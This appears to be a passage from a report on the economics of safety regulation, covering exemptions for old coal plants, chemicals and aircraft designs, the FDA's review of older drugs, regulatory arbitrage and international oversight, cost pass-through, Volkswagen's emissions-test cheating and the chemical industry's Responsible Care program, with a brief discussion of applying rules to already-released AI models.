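| Burden of proof | The regulator must show a danger | The company must show safety |
| Cost of the evidence | Mostly the regulator's | The company's |
| Effect of delay | Postpones the company's spending | Postpones the company's income |
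| Limits on the cost of compliance | Usually | Rarely |

In 1980, the Supreme Court struck down OSHA's limit on benzene, a chemical that causes cancer, because the agency had not shown that the limit would reduce a significant risk. By contrast, the FDA can refuse a new food additive without showing any risk if the company hasn't proved it safe.

Huber's main objection was that new products usually replace old ones, so keeping the new ones out can make people less safe. The FDA banned one type of plastic bottle because traces of a carcinogen leached into the drink. By law, the agency could not consider that exploding glass bottles had injured tens of thousands of Americans a year. Huber wanted a single regulator to compare competing products.

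That is a sensible proposal, but Huber also claimed that new products are almost always safer than the ones they replace. According to the FDA, thalidomide's maker introduced it as a much safer sedative than phenobarbital. Regulators can't compare a new product with an old one until someone has tested the new one, so Huber's case is a better argument for checking old products more strictly than for checking new ones less.

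### How a safety rule can increase harm

Suppose an old plant costs $100 million a year to run and does $60 million a year in expected harm to its neighbors. A new plant would cost $95 million a year, including construction, and do $40 million in harm, so the owner plans to replace the old one. The government then requires every new plant to have equipment that cuts the harm to $10 million but adds $15 million to the annual cost. A new plant now costs $110 million a year, so the owner keeps the old one.

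| Rule | Owner's choice | Owner's cost | Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Build a new plant | $95 million | $40 million | $135 million |
| New plants only | Keep the old plant | $100 million | $60 million | $160 million |
| All plants | Build a safer new plant | $110 million | $10 million | $120 million |

*Annual figures. The last row assumes that adding the equipment to the old plant would cost more than $10 million a year.*

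The equipment is well worth its price, but a rule that covers only new plants leaves everyone worse off than no rule.

The damage is usually temporary, because old plants cost more to maintain as they age. If the old plant's costs rise by $1 million a year, the owner will replace it after about ten years, and the harm will then be lower than it would have been without the rule. The rule's overall effect therefore depends heavily on how long the owner waits.

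For cars, the delay before stricter standards reduced pollution was short. Stavins describes economist Howard Gruenspecht's 1982 study of the pollution standards for new cars that took effect in 1981. Gruenspecht estimated that the standards reduced new car sales by 2 to 5 percent over five years, as people kept older, dirtier cars for longer. He also estimated that carbon monoxide emissions rose by about 1 percent over the first four years, but that by 1990 they would be 4.5 percent lower than without the standards, and hydrocarbon emissions 15 percent lower.

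### Coal plants

Power plants last much longer than cars. In 1977 Congress created New Source Review, a Clean Air Act permit program that in effect required large new coal boilers to have scrubbers, which remove sulfur dioxide from the exhaust. Installing a scrubber on a 100-megawatt boiler cost $25 million to $150 million. Existing boilers were exempt unless their owners modified them in a way that increased emissions.

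Legislators expected the exempt boilers to close after about 30 years. Bialek, Gregory and colleagues found in *Still your grandfather's boiler* (2022) that more than 40 percent of the coal boilers operating in 1977 were still running in 2018. That alone doesn't show that the exemption kept them open, since legislators may have underestimated how long boilers last.

The published version of their study, *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), provides better evidence. It uses data on state pollution rules to help separate the effect of the federal exemption from other influences. It found that the exemption reduced a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60 percent, which implies a fall from about 4 percent to 1.6 percent. At those rates, 85 percent of exempt boilers would still be running after ten years, compared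 with 66 percent without the exemption. Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year.

The researchers estimate that the extra sulfur dioxide causes up to $2.5 billion in damage a year. The 2022 draft estimated $65 billion for 1998 alone, so the amount of damage is much less certain than the delay in retirement.

The exemption also discouraged improvements to old plants. An owner who made a boiler more efficient might run it more often, which could count as an increase in emissions and trigger the requirements for new plants. According to Stavins, some owners probably put off maintenance for fear of triggering those requirements. In 1999 the government began suing utilities for allegedly passing off major upgrades as routine repairs.

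Keeping old plants open does less harm if new ones would be little better. Stavins cites a study covering 1969 to 1983, which found that environmental rules had raised the age of power plants by more than 22 percent. But the study mostly found no significant effect of age on emissions. Stavins recommends a cap on total pollution with tradable permits, which gives owners of old and new plants the same reason to cut emissions. Congress adopted this approach for sulfur dioxide in 1990 but left the exemption for old plants in place.

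Old coal plants still have a large effect on air quality. Most of the roughly 210 plants in EPA data increased their sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxide emissions in 2025, as the government promoted coal and the EPA rolled back pollution rules (Reilly, 2026, *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power*).

### Existing chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required companies to notify the EPA before they made a new chemical, and the agency could restrict or ban it before it went on sale. But more than 62,000 existing chemicals stayed on the market without a review (Bergeson and Engler, *TSCA Chemical Safety*, 2026). To regulate one of them, the EPA had to show that it posed an unreasonable risk and choose the least burdensome remedy.

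In 1989 the EPA tried to ban nearly all products containing asbestos, which scientists had known was extremely toxic since long before 1976. A federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991 because the EPA had not properly considered milder measures or the dangers of substitutes. It upheld the ban only for uses that were not current at the time, so established uses could continue. In the law's first 40 years, the EPA issued only one final, enforceable rule on an existing chemical, according to Mondaq's *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished*.

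Congress reformed the law in 2016, partly because chemical companies wanted a national standard instead of differing state rules. The reform dropped the "least burdensome" test, made the EPA evaluate existing chemicals on a schedule, and let it order companies to test them. Almost ten years later, the EPA had completed final evaluations of only 15 existing chemicals and issued final rules on five. All five rules faced lawsuits. A court has ordered the agency to finish ten evaluations by December 31, 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update*.

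The reform had a faster effect on new chemicals, although most people thought that part of the law already worked. The EPA must now formally determine the risk of each one. Bergeson and Engler report that the agency made more than 700 decisions a year before 2016 but averaged 185 from 2017 to 2024. It now restricts 85 percent of new chemicals, up from about 24 percent, and a review takes well over a year instead of the 180 days the law allows. Both writers work for a law firm that helps companies get chemicals approved, so they have a reason to emphasize delay, but their figures suggest that a reform aimed mainly at old chemicals widened the gap between old and new.

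A law the European Union passed in 2006 treats old and new chemicals more evenly. Companies there generally have to register any chemical they make or import in quantities of at least one metric ton a year, and provide the safety data themselves.

### New versions of old aircraft

Aviation has a milder form of grandfathering. A new aircraft design must meet the latest safety standards, but a maker can certify a new version of an approved design as a change to the existing type certificate. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, the new version may then meet older standards if the change is not significant. If the change is significant, older standards may still apply to parts it doesn't affect, or where meeting the latest standard would add little safety or be impractical. The maker needs a new type certificate only if the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to check almost the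 whole design again.

The 737 MAX is the fourth generation of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. After the two MAX crashes, the FAA asked a panel from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine the approval. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes a mixture of standards dating from 1967 to 2012, the year Boeing applied for approval. The panel found that the rule for approving changed designs had been followed and worked well for individual changes. But the rule did not require anyone to analyze how all the changes would interact with each other, with older systems and with the pilots.

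The FAA may still be right to keep approving new versions of old designs. A study by the research organization Mitre found "no clear safety benefit" in a time limit on such approvals, according to Aviation Week's *FAA's Amended Type Certificate Process Effective, Can Be Improved, Mitre Finds*. Mitre saw more promise in applying newer rules to the parts of an aircraft most critical to safety. Decades of flying have already exposed many of the faults in old designs, an advantage that old coal boilers lack.

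Regulators can also demand improvements without requiring a new certificate. In August 2026 the FAA (2026) approved the 737 MAX 7 as a change to the existing design, but only after Boeing updated its flight-control software and crew alerts and redesigned its engine anti-ice system. The *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) from the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee, which advises the FAA, recommends clearer definitions of the changes that trigger newer standards or a new certificate. The FAA has not yet adopted them.

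### The review of older drugs

When Congress began to require proof of efficacy in 1962, it told the FDA to apply the new test to drugs the agency had cleared only for safety since 1938, so most drugs already on sale got no exemption. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* describes the process, which began with an outside review of more than 3,400 drugs.

The FDA hired the National Academy of Sciences in 1966, and 30 panels of six experts spent three years judging about 16,000 claims of effectiveness. Companies had to submit the evidence for their own drugs. The panels found only 12 percent of the drugs effective for everything their makers claimed. The FDA then made its own decision on each drug, and a company could ask for a hearing if the FDA ruled against it.

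By 1984 the FDA had finished 98 percent of the review. It had found about 2,225 of the drugs effective for at least one use (Karst, 2016, *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*), so more than 1,100 had failed. The decisions also covered copies and close relatives of each drug, which the FDA estimated at five for every drug it reviewed. If the failed drugs had as many copies and relatives as the rest, more than 6,000 products lost their right to be on the market.

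The burden of proof probably explains much of the difference between this review and the EPA's record on chemicals. A drug company without good evidence lost approval for its drug, whereas the EPA itself had to build a case against each chemical. The FDA also had far fewer products to examine, and no one had to rebuild a factory when it removed an ineffective drug.

Companies could still gain from delay, because a drug can stay on sale until the FDA makes a final decision. In May 2026 the agency ruled against a hormone combination for symptoms of menopause, ending a case that had lasted 50 years (Lachman Consultants' *After 50 Years FDA Finalizes DESI Notice on Estrogen-Androgen Fixed Combination Drug* (2026)). By late August it had twice postponed the decision's effective date (notice listed in ModernAction's *Drugs for Human Use; Drug Efficacy Study Implementation* (2026)). The FDA lists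 five other cases as still open.

### What exemptions do to the measured cost

A safety cost measured only on new products overstates what the whole industry absorbed. If a rule adds 15 percent to the cost of new plants, and 5 plants in 100 are new, the industry's average cost rises by only 0.75 percent. The overstatement shrinks for cars as new ones replace old ones, until nearly every car on the road has the required equipment. It lasted for decades for coal plants because many owners kept their exempt boilers.

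An industry's spending on safety can also understate what a rule costs. In the plant example, the owner spends nothing on safety equipment under the rule for new plants. But the owner pays $5 million a year more than without the rule, and the neighbors suffer an extra $20 million in harm.

Legislators would face the same choice with AI models that companies have already released. Exempting them would make a law easier to pass, but it would give customers a reason to keep using older models that are cheaper and less safe. The exemption might not matter for long, because developers replace their models far more often than utilities replace power plants. A new model may be more dangerous than the one it replaces because it is more capable, so the case for stricter rules is stronger for new models than for most new products.

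It would be practical to apply a rule to existing models that run on a developer's own servers, since the developer can change or withdraw them. It would be much harder to apply it to models that people have already downloaded. If lawmakers exempted existing models, they would also have to decide how much a developer could change one before it counted as new.

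## What happens when an industry can move to a country with weaker rules?

Moving abroad lets a company escape rules on how it makes something, but usually not rules on what it sells. A battery recycler that moves to Mexico no longer has to meet American limits on factory pollution, but a car maker with a factory there must still meet American standards for the cars it sells in the United States. Moving production, testing or registration to a place with weaker rules is called regulatory arbitrage. It happens, but most industries have moved less than opponents of strict rules predicted.

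### Two predictions

One prediction is that governments will compete by weakening their rules. If strict rules drive companies away, each government has a reason to relax its own, and its neighbors then have a reason to relax theirs further. In 1933 Justice Louis Brandeis described American states' competition to register companies as a race "not of diligence but of laxity".

The political scientist David Vogel argued in *Trading Up* (1995) that trade can also spread strict rules. California set tougher limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country, and car makers met them so they could sell cars there. Other states adopted California's limits, and in 1990 Congress moved the national standards toward them. The law professor Anu Bradford made a similar argument about the European Union in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). In her account, a large market can export its rules if it has capable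 regulators, if it regulates something that can't easily leave, such as consumers, and if companies find it cheaper to make one version of a product than several.

The invented heater company from earlier shows when each prediction should hold. Its safer burner adds $40 to the cost of a heater. Suppose the company also sells 50,000 heaters a year in a country with no burner rule. Fitting the old burner there would save $2 million a year, but if maintaining a second design costs more than that, the company will sell the safer heater in both countries. Now suppose the rule instead requires factory precautions that add $40 to the cost of each heater. Moving production to a country without that rule would save $40 on every heater, including those shipped back home. Whether AI work could move abroad depends partly on whether the rules apply to the product being sold or to how it is made.

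Even a rule on products may protect only the people in the country that imposes it. Until 2017, Nissan built the Tsuru, a small car without air bags, in Mexico for Mexican buyers. It also built the Versa there for American buyers, with all the equipment US law required. Building different cars for the two markets was cheap enough that American standards did not protect Mexican drivers.

### How countries check each other

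Harmonization is agreement among countries to use the same rules or accept each other's approvals. It gives companies less reason to move, but only if someone checks that countries apply the rules they agreed to.

Aviation has the strongest system. The Chicago Convention of 1944 created what became the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that sets minimum standards. Countries must recognize each other's aircraft certificates and pilot licenses if they meet those standards. ICAO audits national authorities and publishes the results, but it can't fine a country or ground its airlines.

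The United States can penalize weak oversight more directly. Since 1992 the FAA has assessed whether countries whose airlines fly to the United States oversee them to ICAO standards. If a country fails, its airlines can keep their existing American routes but can't add any, and American airlines can't sell seats on the foreign airlines' flights under their own flight numbers. The FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021 and did not restore its rating until September 2023. The European Union goes further and bans unsafe airlines, sometimes every airline that a country oversees.

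Drug regulators have shared trial standards since 1990, when American, European and Japanese regulators and drug companies founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation. Its guidelines cover how to run a trial, protect patients and present the results, so a company can use much of the same evidence in many countries. Each regulator still makes its own approval decisions and can inspect trial sites abroad. The council has no real penalty for a country with poor oversight, but regulators can reject evidence from that country. In 2015, after French inspectors found manipulated data at a testing company in India, the EU suspended approvals for about 700 generic products, counting each strength separately.

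Under a 1958 UN agreement, countries that apply the same UN regulation accept each other's approvals of vehicles and parts. A working group called WP.29 can adopt new regulations at each of its three meetings a year, according to a Council of the EU document. If a product doesn't match its approval, another country can stop its sale and ask the authority that approved it to correct the problem. But manufacturers can choose which authority to apply to, and authorities earn fees from the work. After Volkswagen's emissions cheating came to light in 2015, the EU gave the European Commission power to test cars itself and fine manufacturers.

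The United States never joined the 1958 agreement, because its carmakers certify their own cars and there is no government approval for other countries to recognize. It did join a 1998 agreement on writing common technical rules. Members that vote for a rule must consider adopting it but can decide not to, and they don't have to accept each other's cars.

International oversight of nuclear safety depends mainly on peer pressure. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, countries report on their own plants every three years and answer questions from other members. A country that gives poor answers faces no penalty. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends review teams only when a government invites them, and the operators' association keeps its plant reviews confidential. In 2007 an agency team recommended that Japan clarify its nuclear regulator's role, but Japan did not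 reorganize the system until after the Fukushima accident.

Countries have sometimes used a stronger incentive than the reviews. The EU required Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria to close old Soviet-designed reactors as a condition of membership. Lithuania shut its two reactors, which had supplied most of its electricity, in 2004 and 2009. The reviews alone had never led to anything comparable.

### How much polluting industry has moved?

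Early studies found little sign that environmental rules drove factories abroad. In a 1995 review, Adam Jaffe and colleagues concluded that any effect on American manufacturers' competitiveness was small or hard to detect. Later researchers found clearer effects by comparing industries or companies whose costs rose by different amounts.

Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor (2008) studied American trade with Canada and Mexico from 1977 to 1986. Net imports grew most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most. For the average industry, the change in net imports that they attributed to these costs equaled about 10 percent of the growth in trade. Rema Hanna (2010) found that stricter American air pollution rules led affected multinational companies to increase their foreign assets by about 5 percent and their foreign output by about 9 percent. But the heavily regulated companies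 did not especially favor developing countries, which they would have done if they were mainly looking for the weakest rules.

Relocation also explains little of the drop in air pollution from American manufacturing. Joseph Shapiro and Reed Walker (2018) found that manufacturers' emissions of major air pollutants fell by about 60 percent between 1990 and 2008 while output grew. Most of the fall came from factories making the same kinds of product with less pollution, not from a shift toward cleaner products.

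An average across industries can understate how much the most mobile ones move. In 2009 a new American limit on airborne lead took effect, ten times as strict as the old one. Shinsuke Tanaka, Kensuke Teshima and Eric Verhoogen (2022) found that lead battery recycling then shifted toward Mexico and that low birth weight became more common near Mexican recycling plants. Used batteries are easy to truck across a border, and the recovered lead is the same wherever the work is done, so the limit moved some of the harm from Americans to Mexicans.

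### Ships and flags of convenience

A shipowner can change the rules that apply to a ship by registering it in another country, without moving anything. The country of registration is responsible for enforcing safety standards on the ship, and some countries register ships for owners with no other connection to them. Critics call these flags of convenience. Ships registered in Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands make up nearly half of the world fleet by carrying capacity. Lower taxes and the freedom to hire cheaper crews explain much of the appeal of these flags, so not all of the shift to them is evidence that owners are avoiding safety rules.

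In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-registered tanker, ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tons of oil. Fourteen European maritime authorities agreed in 1982 to inspect foreign ships in their ports and share the results. Inspectors can detain an unsafe ship until its owner repairs it, and repeated detentions can lead to a ban from the region's ports. The authorities also rank countries by how often ships registered there are detained, and they inspect ships from low-ranked countries more often.

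Registering a ship under a lax flag therefore became expensive for owners who needed European ports. In the late 1990s, about one inspection in ten led to a detention. In recent years it has been about one in 25, even though inspectors now focus more on risky ships. Liberia and the Marshall Islands, once associated with lax standards, now have good inspection records. But port inspections work only on ships that visit strict ports. The "shadow fleet" of old tankers carrying sanctioned oil mostly avoids those ports, and some of these ships sail under false flags.

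A country can also use control of its ports to impose an expensive design on foreign ships. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill in Alaska, Congress passed a law in 1990 that phased in double hulls for oil tankers visiting American ports, wherever they were registered. A double hull adds roughly a tenth or more to the cost of building a tanker. Two years later the UN's shipping agency adopted a similar requirement for the rest of the world.

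### Drug ingredients and missing inspections

American rules on drug manufacturing apply to any plant that supplies the United States, wherever it is, but moving abroad can make them harder to enforce because the plants are farther from the inspectors. According to the FDA, 72 percent of the plants making active ingredients for the American market were in other countries in August 2019. Lower wages and other lower costs account for much of that.

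GAO, Congress's audit office, estimated in 2008 that the FDA inspected American drug plants about once every 2.7 years. At the rate it was inspecting foreign plants, the FDA would have needed more than 13 years to visit each one once. That year American hospitals discovered that some of their heparin, a blood thinner, contained a cheap contaminant from China. The FDA had never inspected the plant that supplied the ingredient, because it had confused the plant with another that had a similar name. Doctors and hospitals reported as many as 81 deaths that may have been connected to the drug.

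Congress gave the FDA more money for foreign inspections in 2012, and the gap between foreign and domestic inspections narrowed. The pandemic then stopped most visits, and GAO found that the agency did over a third fewer drug inspections in 2023 than in 2019. Foreign plants have usually had weeks of notice, while American plants get surprise visits. The FDA said in 2025 that it would make more surprise visits abroad. It can also block imports from a plant that fails or refuses an inspection, which is a severe penalty but doesn't address problems that inspectors miss.

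### Union Carbide's two plants

Union Carbide handled methyl isocyanate both at Institute, West Virginia, and at Bhopal, India, the site of the 1984 gas leak. The West Virginia plant had a computer system to monitor the process and warn staff of leaks. Workers in Bhopal had unreliable gauges and often noticed leaks when their eyes began to water. To save money, the Bhopal plant had also cut the crew on its methyl isocyanate unit from 12 to 6 per shift.

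Union Carbide ran a much less safe plant in India, where officials demanded less, than in West Virginia. But it built the Indian plant to supply Indian farmers, and the Indian government wanted foreign companies to manufacture locally, so the comparison isn't evidence that the company moved there to escape American rules. The West Virginia plant was not especially safe either. It had at least 28 small leaks of methyl isocyanate in the five years before the Bhopal disaster, and in August 1985 a leak of another toxic chemical there sent about 135 people to hospitals.

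### The 2025 statement on car standards

A product must meet the rules of the country where it is sold, unless that country's government agrees to accept another country's rules. In August 2025 the United States and the EU said in a joint statement on trade that they "intend to accept and provide mutual recognition to each other's standards" for cars (European Commission, 2025). Negotiators had discussed the idea in 2015 during talks on a broader trade agreement, as WardsAuto's *U.S.-EU Trade Talks Focus on Vehicle Harmonization* reported, but those talks never led to an agreement.

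Mutual recognition would save carmakers the expense of meeting both EU and American rules, and they could choose the cheaper set. Responding to the EU's deal with the United States, the director of ETSC, a European road safety group, said the EU had "waved the white flag on road safety" (ETSC's *Mutual recognition deal with U.S. will cost lives on Europe's roads* (2025)). ETSC's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards* lists equipment that the EU requires and the United States doesn't, including systems that warn drowsy drivers, help drivers obey speed limits and keep cars in their lanes. The EU has also required car fronts that do less harm to pedestrians since 2005. The American standard for automatic braking is stricter than the EU's, but carmakers don't have to meet it yet.

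By early December 2026, the EU and the United States did not appear to have agreed on how recognition of car standards would work. In June, the EU approved the tariff cuts it had promised in the same statement, according to EUbusiness' *EU gives final approval to EU-US trade tariffs deal* (2026). EU trade ministers reviewed relations with the United States on November 30, but the summary in the Council of the EU's *Foreign Affairs Council (Trade)* (2026) doesn't mention car standards.

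The two sides have meanwhile argued about a much smaller opening. Importers can bring American pickups into the EU through individual approval, which lets unusual vehicles meet national requirements instead of the full European ones. About 7,000 American pickups and SUVs entered this way in 2024, according to Dealerfloor (2026), fewer than one in a thousand of the new cars sold in the EU. In December 2025 American car makers complained that a draft revision of the rules left out US safety standards. The Commission told WardsAuto that the revision did not contradict the joint statement, and that its approval rules would reflect mutual recognition once the two sides agreed on it. *EU rules on pick-up trucks draw US automaker pushback* (Vimal, 2026) reported that the American ambassador to the EU had joined the dispute by April.

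European car rules are still getting stricter. In November three committees of the European Parliament backed new requirements, including a system to detect children left in cars (The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety* (2026)). Britain has left the EU, but notes from a UK government (2026) meeting in May describe a presumption that its car rules will stay aligned with the EU's in key areas. Bradford's theory predicts this for a smaller neighbor whose car makers depend on the European market.

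Japan gave way much faster. In February 2026 it began accepting certain American-made cars without further testing if they had passed American certification, as it had promised in a tariff agreement (MLex's *Japan creates fast-track approval for US-made cars under tariff pact* (2026)). Toyota (2026) was one of the first companies to use the new system and now sells its American-built Tundra pickup and Highlander SUV in Japan. A country can therefore lose control of a product standard through trade negotiations even if no factory moves.

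### Could one country hold a high safety cost alone?

Congress required companies to prove that their drugs worked nine years before Britain did, and companies kept selling in the American market despite the cost. A small country would have less power to impose such a rule, because a company could choose not to sell a drug there.

A country with a large market could also maintain costly safety rules for cars on its own, as long as it didn't agree to accept weaker foreign standards. Foreign carmakers already pay to meet American rules. A small country that required its own expensive equipment would probably get fewer models and higher prices.

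The United States or the EU could impose an expensive aircraft design rule on its own, because no maker of large airliners can afford to lose either market. Rules on airlines are harder for one country to maintain if others don't adopt them. Foreign airlines can't carry passengers between American cities, so they can't undercut American airlines on domestic routes. But they do compete on international routes, and their own governments set their pilots' rest and experience requirements.

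A country acting alone can impose almost any safety cost on nuclear power if its electricity customers will pay, because reactors can't move and power lines can carry only limited imports. Germany went as far as closing all its reactors, the last three in April 2023, but that doesn't protect it from an accident at a neighbor's plant.

Chemical plants are the most doubtful case, because many of their products are easy to ship and the rules apply to how the products are made. The American and European accident rules have not driven out plants in obvious numbers, but they cost too little to justify moving one. If a rule cost 10 percent of sales, a country acting alone would probably lose production of chemicals that are cheap to ship. It could try to apply the rule to imports too, but it would then need to inspect plants abroad, which the FDA has struggled to do even for drugs.

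## What made companies able to bear the costs and unable to evade them?

Companies could bear large safety costs mainly because their competitors had to pay them too, which let the whole industry raise its prices. The costs were hard to evade where a regulator could keep a product off the market and someone could check whether it met the rules. Voluntary agreements have been much less reliable, and the most successful one was backed by a government regulator.

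### Who pays when costs rise

In a competitive market, pass-through (the share of a cost increase that reaches customers) depends on how strongly buyers and sellers respond to price. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 percent. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which production falls when sellers receive 1 percent less. Weyl and Fabinger (2012), in *Pass-through as an Economic Tool*, derive the standard formula:

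Pass-through = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

Customers pay part of a new cost through a higher price, and sellers absorb the rest. Purchases fall by the demand elasticity times the customers' part, and production falls by the supply elasticity times the sellers' part. Purchases and production have to fall by the same amount, or goods would pile up unsold or run short, so the side that responds less to price pays more of the cost.

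Suppose 20 companies of equal size make $1,000 gas heaters, and a rule requires all of them to fit a safer burner that adds $40 to the cost of each heater. If the supply elasticity is 3 and the demand elasticity is 1, the companies pass three-quarters of the added cost on to buyers. The price rises by $30, the companies absorb $10 per heater, and sales fall by about 3 percent.

If the rule applied to only one of the 20 companies, which makes a twentieth of the heaters, the market price would rise by only a twentieth as much, or $1.50. The company would have to absorb the other $38.50 on each heater. It would cut production by about 12 percent while its competitors expanded.

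Companies also pass on less of the cost if customers can easily switch to something else. If electric heaters were a good alternative and the elasticity of demand for gas heaters were 3, only half of the cost would reach customers, even if the rule covered every maker of gas heaters.

The formula applies to per-unit costs. A one-off cost, such as a laboratory test or a drug trial, doesn't make the next unit more expensive to produce, so it gives a company no direct reason to raise its price. Drug makers rely on patents to recover such costs. Monopolies also behave differently, because their pass-through depends on the shape of the demand curve. If the curve is a straight line and each unit costs the same to make, a monopoly passes on half of any increase in that cost.

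*Pass-Through of Own and Rival Cost Shocks* (Muehlegger and Sweeney, 2017) measured how much competitors' costs affect prices in American oil refining. The fracking boom made crude oil much cheaper for some refineries than for nearby competitors selling identical fuel. The paper used the resulting price changes to predict the effect of a carbon tax that would cost the average refinery $1.43 a barrel.

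| Who pays the tax | Rise in price per barrel | Share passed on |
|---|---|---|
| One refinery | $0.08 | 6% |
| That refinery and its regional competitors | $0.38 | 27% |
| All American refineries | $0.46 | 32% |
| All American refineries and importers | $1.37 | 96% |

The tax is hypothetical, and refiners might not respond to it exactly as they did to the price of crude, but the differences are so large that the pattern is probably right. Taxing imports too triples the share of the cost that customers pay. So if a country regulates only its own producers and foreign competitors can sell there freely, its producers bear most of the cost.

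A tax on all refiners would help some of them. Muehlegger and Sweeney predict that 45 percent of refiners would raise prices by more than their own tax bill, because their competitors pollute more and would pay more tax. Companies that can meet a rule cheaply therefore have a reason to support it.

### The conditions for enforcing a costly rule

Six conditions recur in the industries that have paid for safety:

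1. The rule covers every rival, so nobody can undercut a company that complies.
2. Customers have few substitutes, so they keep buying when the price rises.
3. A regulator controls entry to the market and can refuse a product before it earns anything.
4. Tests or inspections can detect breaches.
5. Penalties exceed the gain from cheating, after allowing for the chance of escaping detection. If a company would gain $100 million by cheating and has a 10 percent chance of getting caught, the penalty has to exceed $1 billion.
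6. Liability adds pressure, because people whom a product injures can sue even if no regulator acts.

The table scores American industries on each condition, based on the history in earlier sections.

| | Cars | Nuclear plants | Drugs | Aviation | Chemical plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every rival covered | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| Few substitutes | Partial | Weak for new plants, strong for running ones | Strong | Strong for airlines, weak for private planes | Partial |
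| Control of entry | Weak | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Detection | Strong | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Penalties | Partial | Strong | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| Liability | Strong | Weak | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| Size of the cost | About 6% of a 2019 car's price | 12–21% of original cost over eight years at one running plant; unknown for new plants | The 1962 law probably doubled the cost of a new drug in its first decade | No reliable total | Less than 0.05% of sales for the 2024 expansion |
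| How long it lasted | Since 1968 | Running plants kept paying; new orders stopped after 1978 | Since 1962 | Since before 1958 | Core rules since 1986–1996; later additions mostly repealed or under threat |

*The scores are judgments, not measurements. The costs use different units, so they can't be ranked precisely.*

The drug industry scores well on nearly every condition and has borne a very large cost for more than 60 years. Chemical plants have the weakest scores and the smallest measured cost. This fits the idea that the conditions matter, but we can't tell from five industries which of the six matters most, since several tend to occur together. The person who assigned the scores also already knew how each industry had turned out.

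The table includes these five industries because governments regulate them heavily, so it leaves out industries that met the conditions but never faced a costly rule, and industries that defeated one. It also can't show the most that an industry could bear. Chemical companies have paid little under these rules partly because regulators have required little of them, and they might have survived a much larger cost.

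Comparisons within an industry are better evidence than comparisons between industries because fewer other things differ. Utilities paid for safety at their running reactors but stopped ordering new ones, and airlines kept buying certified aircraft while many private pilots stopped. In both industries, the lack of a substitute made a large difference to whether buyers kept paying.

Regulators don't always need to control entry to make companies bear safety costs. Carmakers certify their own cars, yet they have paid for safety equipment for half a century, partly because anyone who takes a car apart can see whether it has an air bag.

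### Volkswagen's diesel software

Emissions are harder to check than air bags. Regulators do control which cars enter the market, because a maker needs an EPA certificate before it can sell a model in the United States, according to California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Volkswagen got certificates for its diesel cars by cheating on the emissions test, and sold about 482,000 of the cars from model years 2009 to 2015, according to MotorwayAmerica's *EPA charges Volkswagen with diesel engine emissions controls violations*.

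The standard emissions test took place in a laboratory and followed a known pattern of speeds. Volkswagen installed software that recognized the test and turned the emission controls fully on. In normal driving the software made them less effective, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

Routine checks missed Volkswagen's test-detecting software for years. Manufacturers did most of the testing of cars already on the road, and the EPA itself tested only a few dozen vehicles a year. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working with the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, measured emissions from diesel cars in actual use (DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*). They used portable instruments on ordinary roads, where the software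 did not detect a test.

Even then, Volkswagen held out for more than a year. It blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a supposed fix, but California's regulators tested them again and found that emissions were still too high. Regulators' control over which cars could be sold had not prevented the cheating, but they used that control to end it. They made clear that they would not certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models without an explanation, and the company admitted to the software in September 2015.

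Stronger penalties would probably have done less to prevent Volkswagen's emissions cheating than a few unannounced road tests. The EPA could already seek up to $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion for 482,000 cars. If cheating was worth $1 billion to Volkswagen, a manager who considered only expected profit would still have cheated as long as the chance of getting caught was below about 5.5 percent. The scandal eventually cost the company more than €30 billion worldwide.

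Lawsuits have put less consistent pressure on the wider industry. In July 2026 London's High Court largely sided with a group of carmakers in claims over diesel emissions, and in October it refused the claimants permission to appeal, according to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026).

### Responsible Care

Companies sometimes try to coordinate on safety without waiting for a government. The American chemical industry adopted its Responsible Care program in 1989, five years after the Bhopal disaster. Over the 1980s, the share of the public with a favorable view of the industry had fallen from 30 percent to 14 percent. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so an accident at one company could hurt others that had been careful.

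Every member of the main trade association had to join. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes six codes covering more than 100 management practices, from preventing pollution to talking with neighbors. The codes told companies what kinds of programs to run but set no targets for results. Members graded their own progress, and one of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

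King and Lenox tested the program with data on 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's reported emissions by toxicity and compared the result with the level expected for a plant of that size making similar products. Members began with higher emissions than comparable companies. In one analysis, they then improved more slowly than nonmembers, but in another, which controlled for lasting differences between companies, membership had no significant effect.

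The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could report real progress without having done better than anyone else. King and Lenox suggest that some companies used membership to hide poor performance. The program may also have increased outside pressure on nonmembers, which would make it look less effective than it was.

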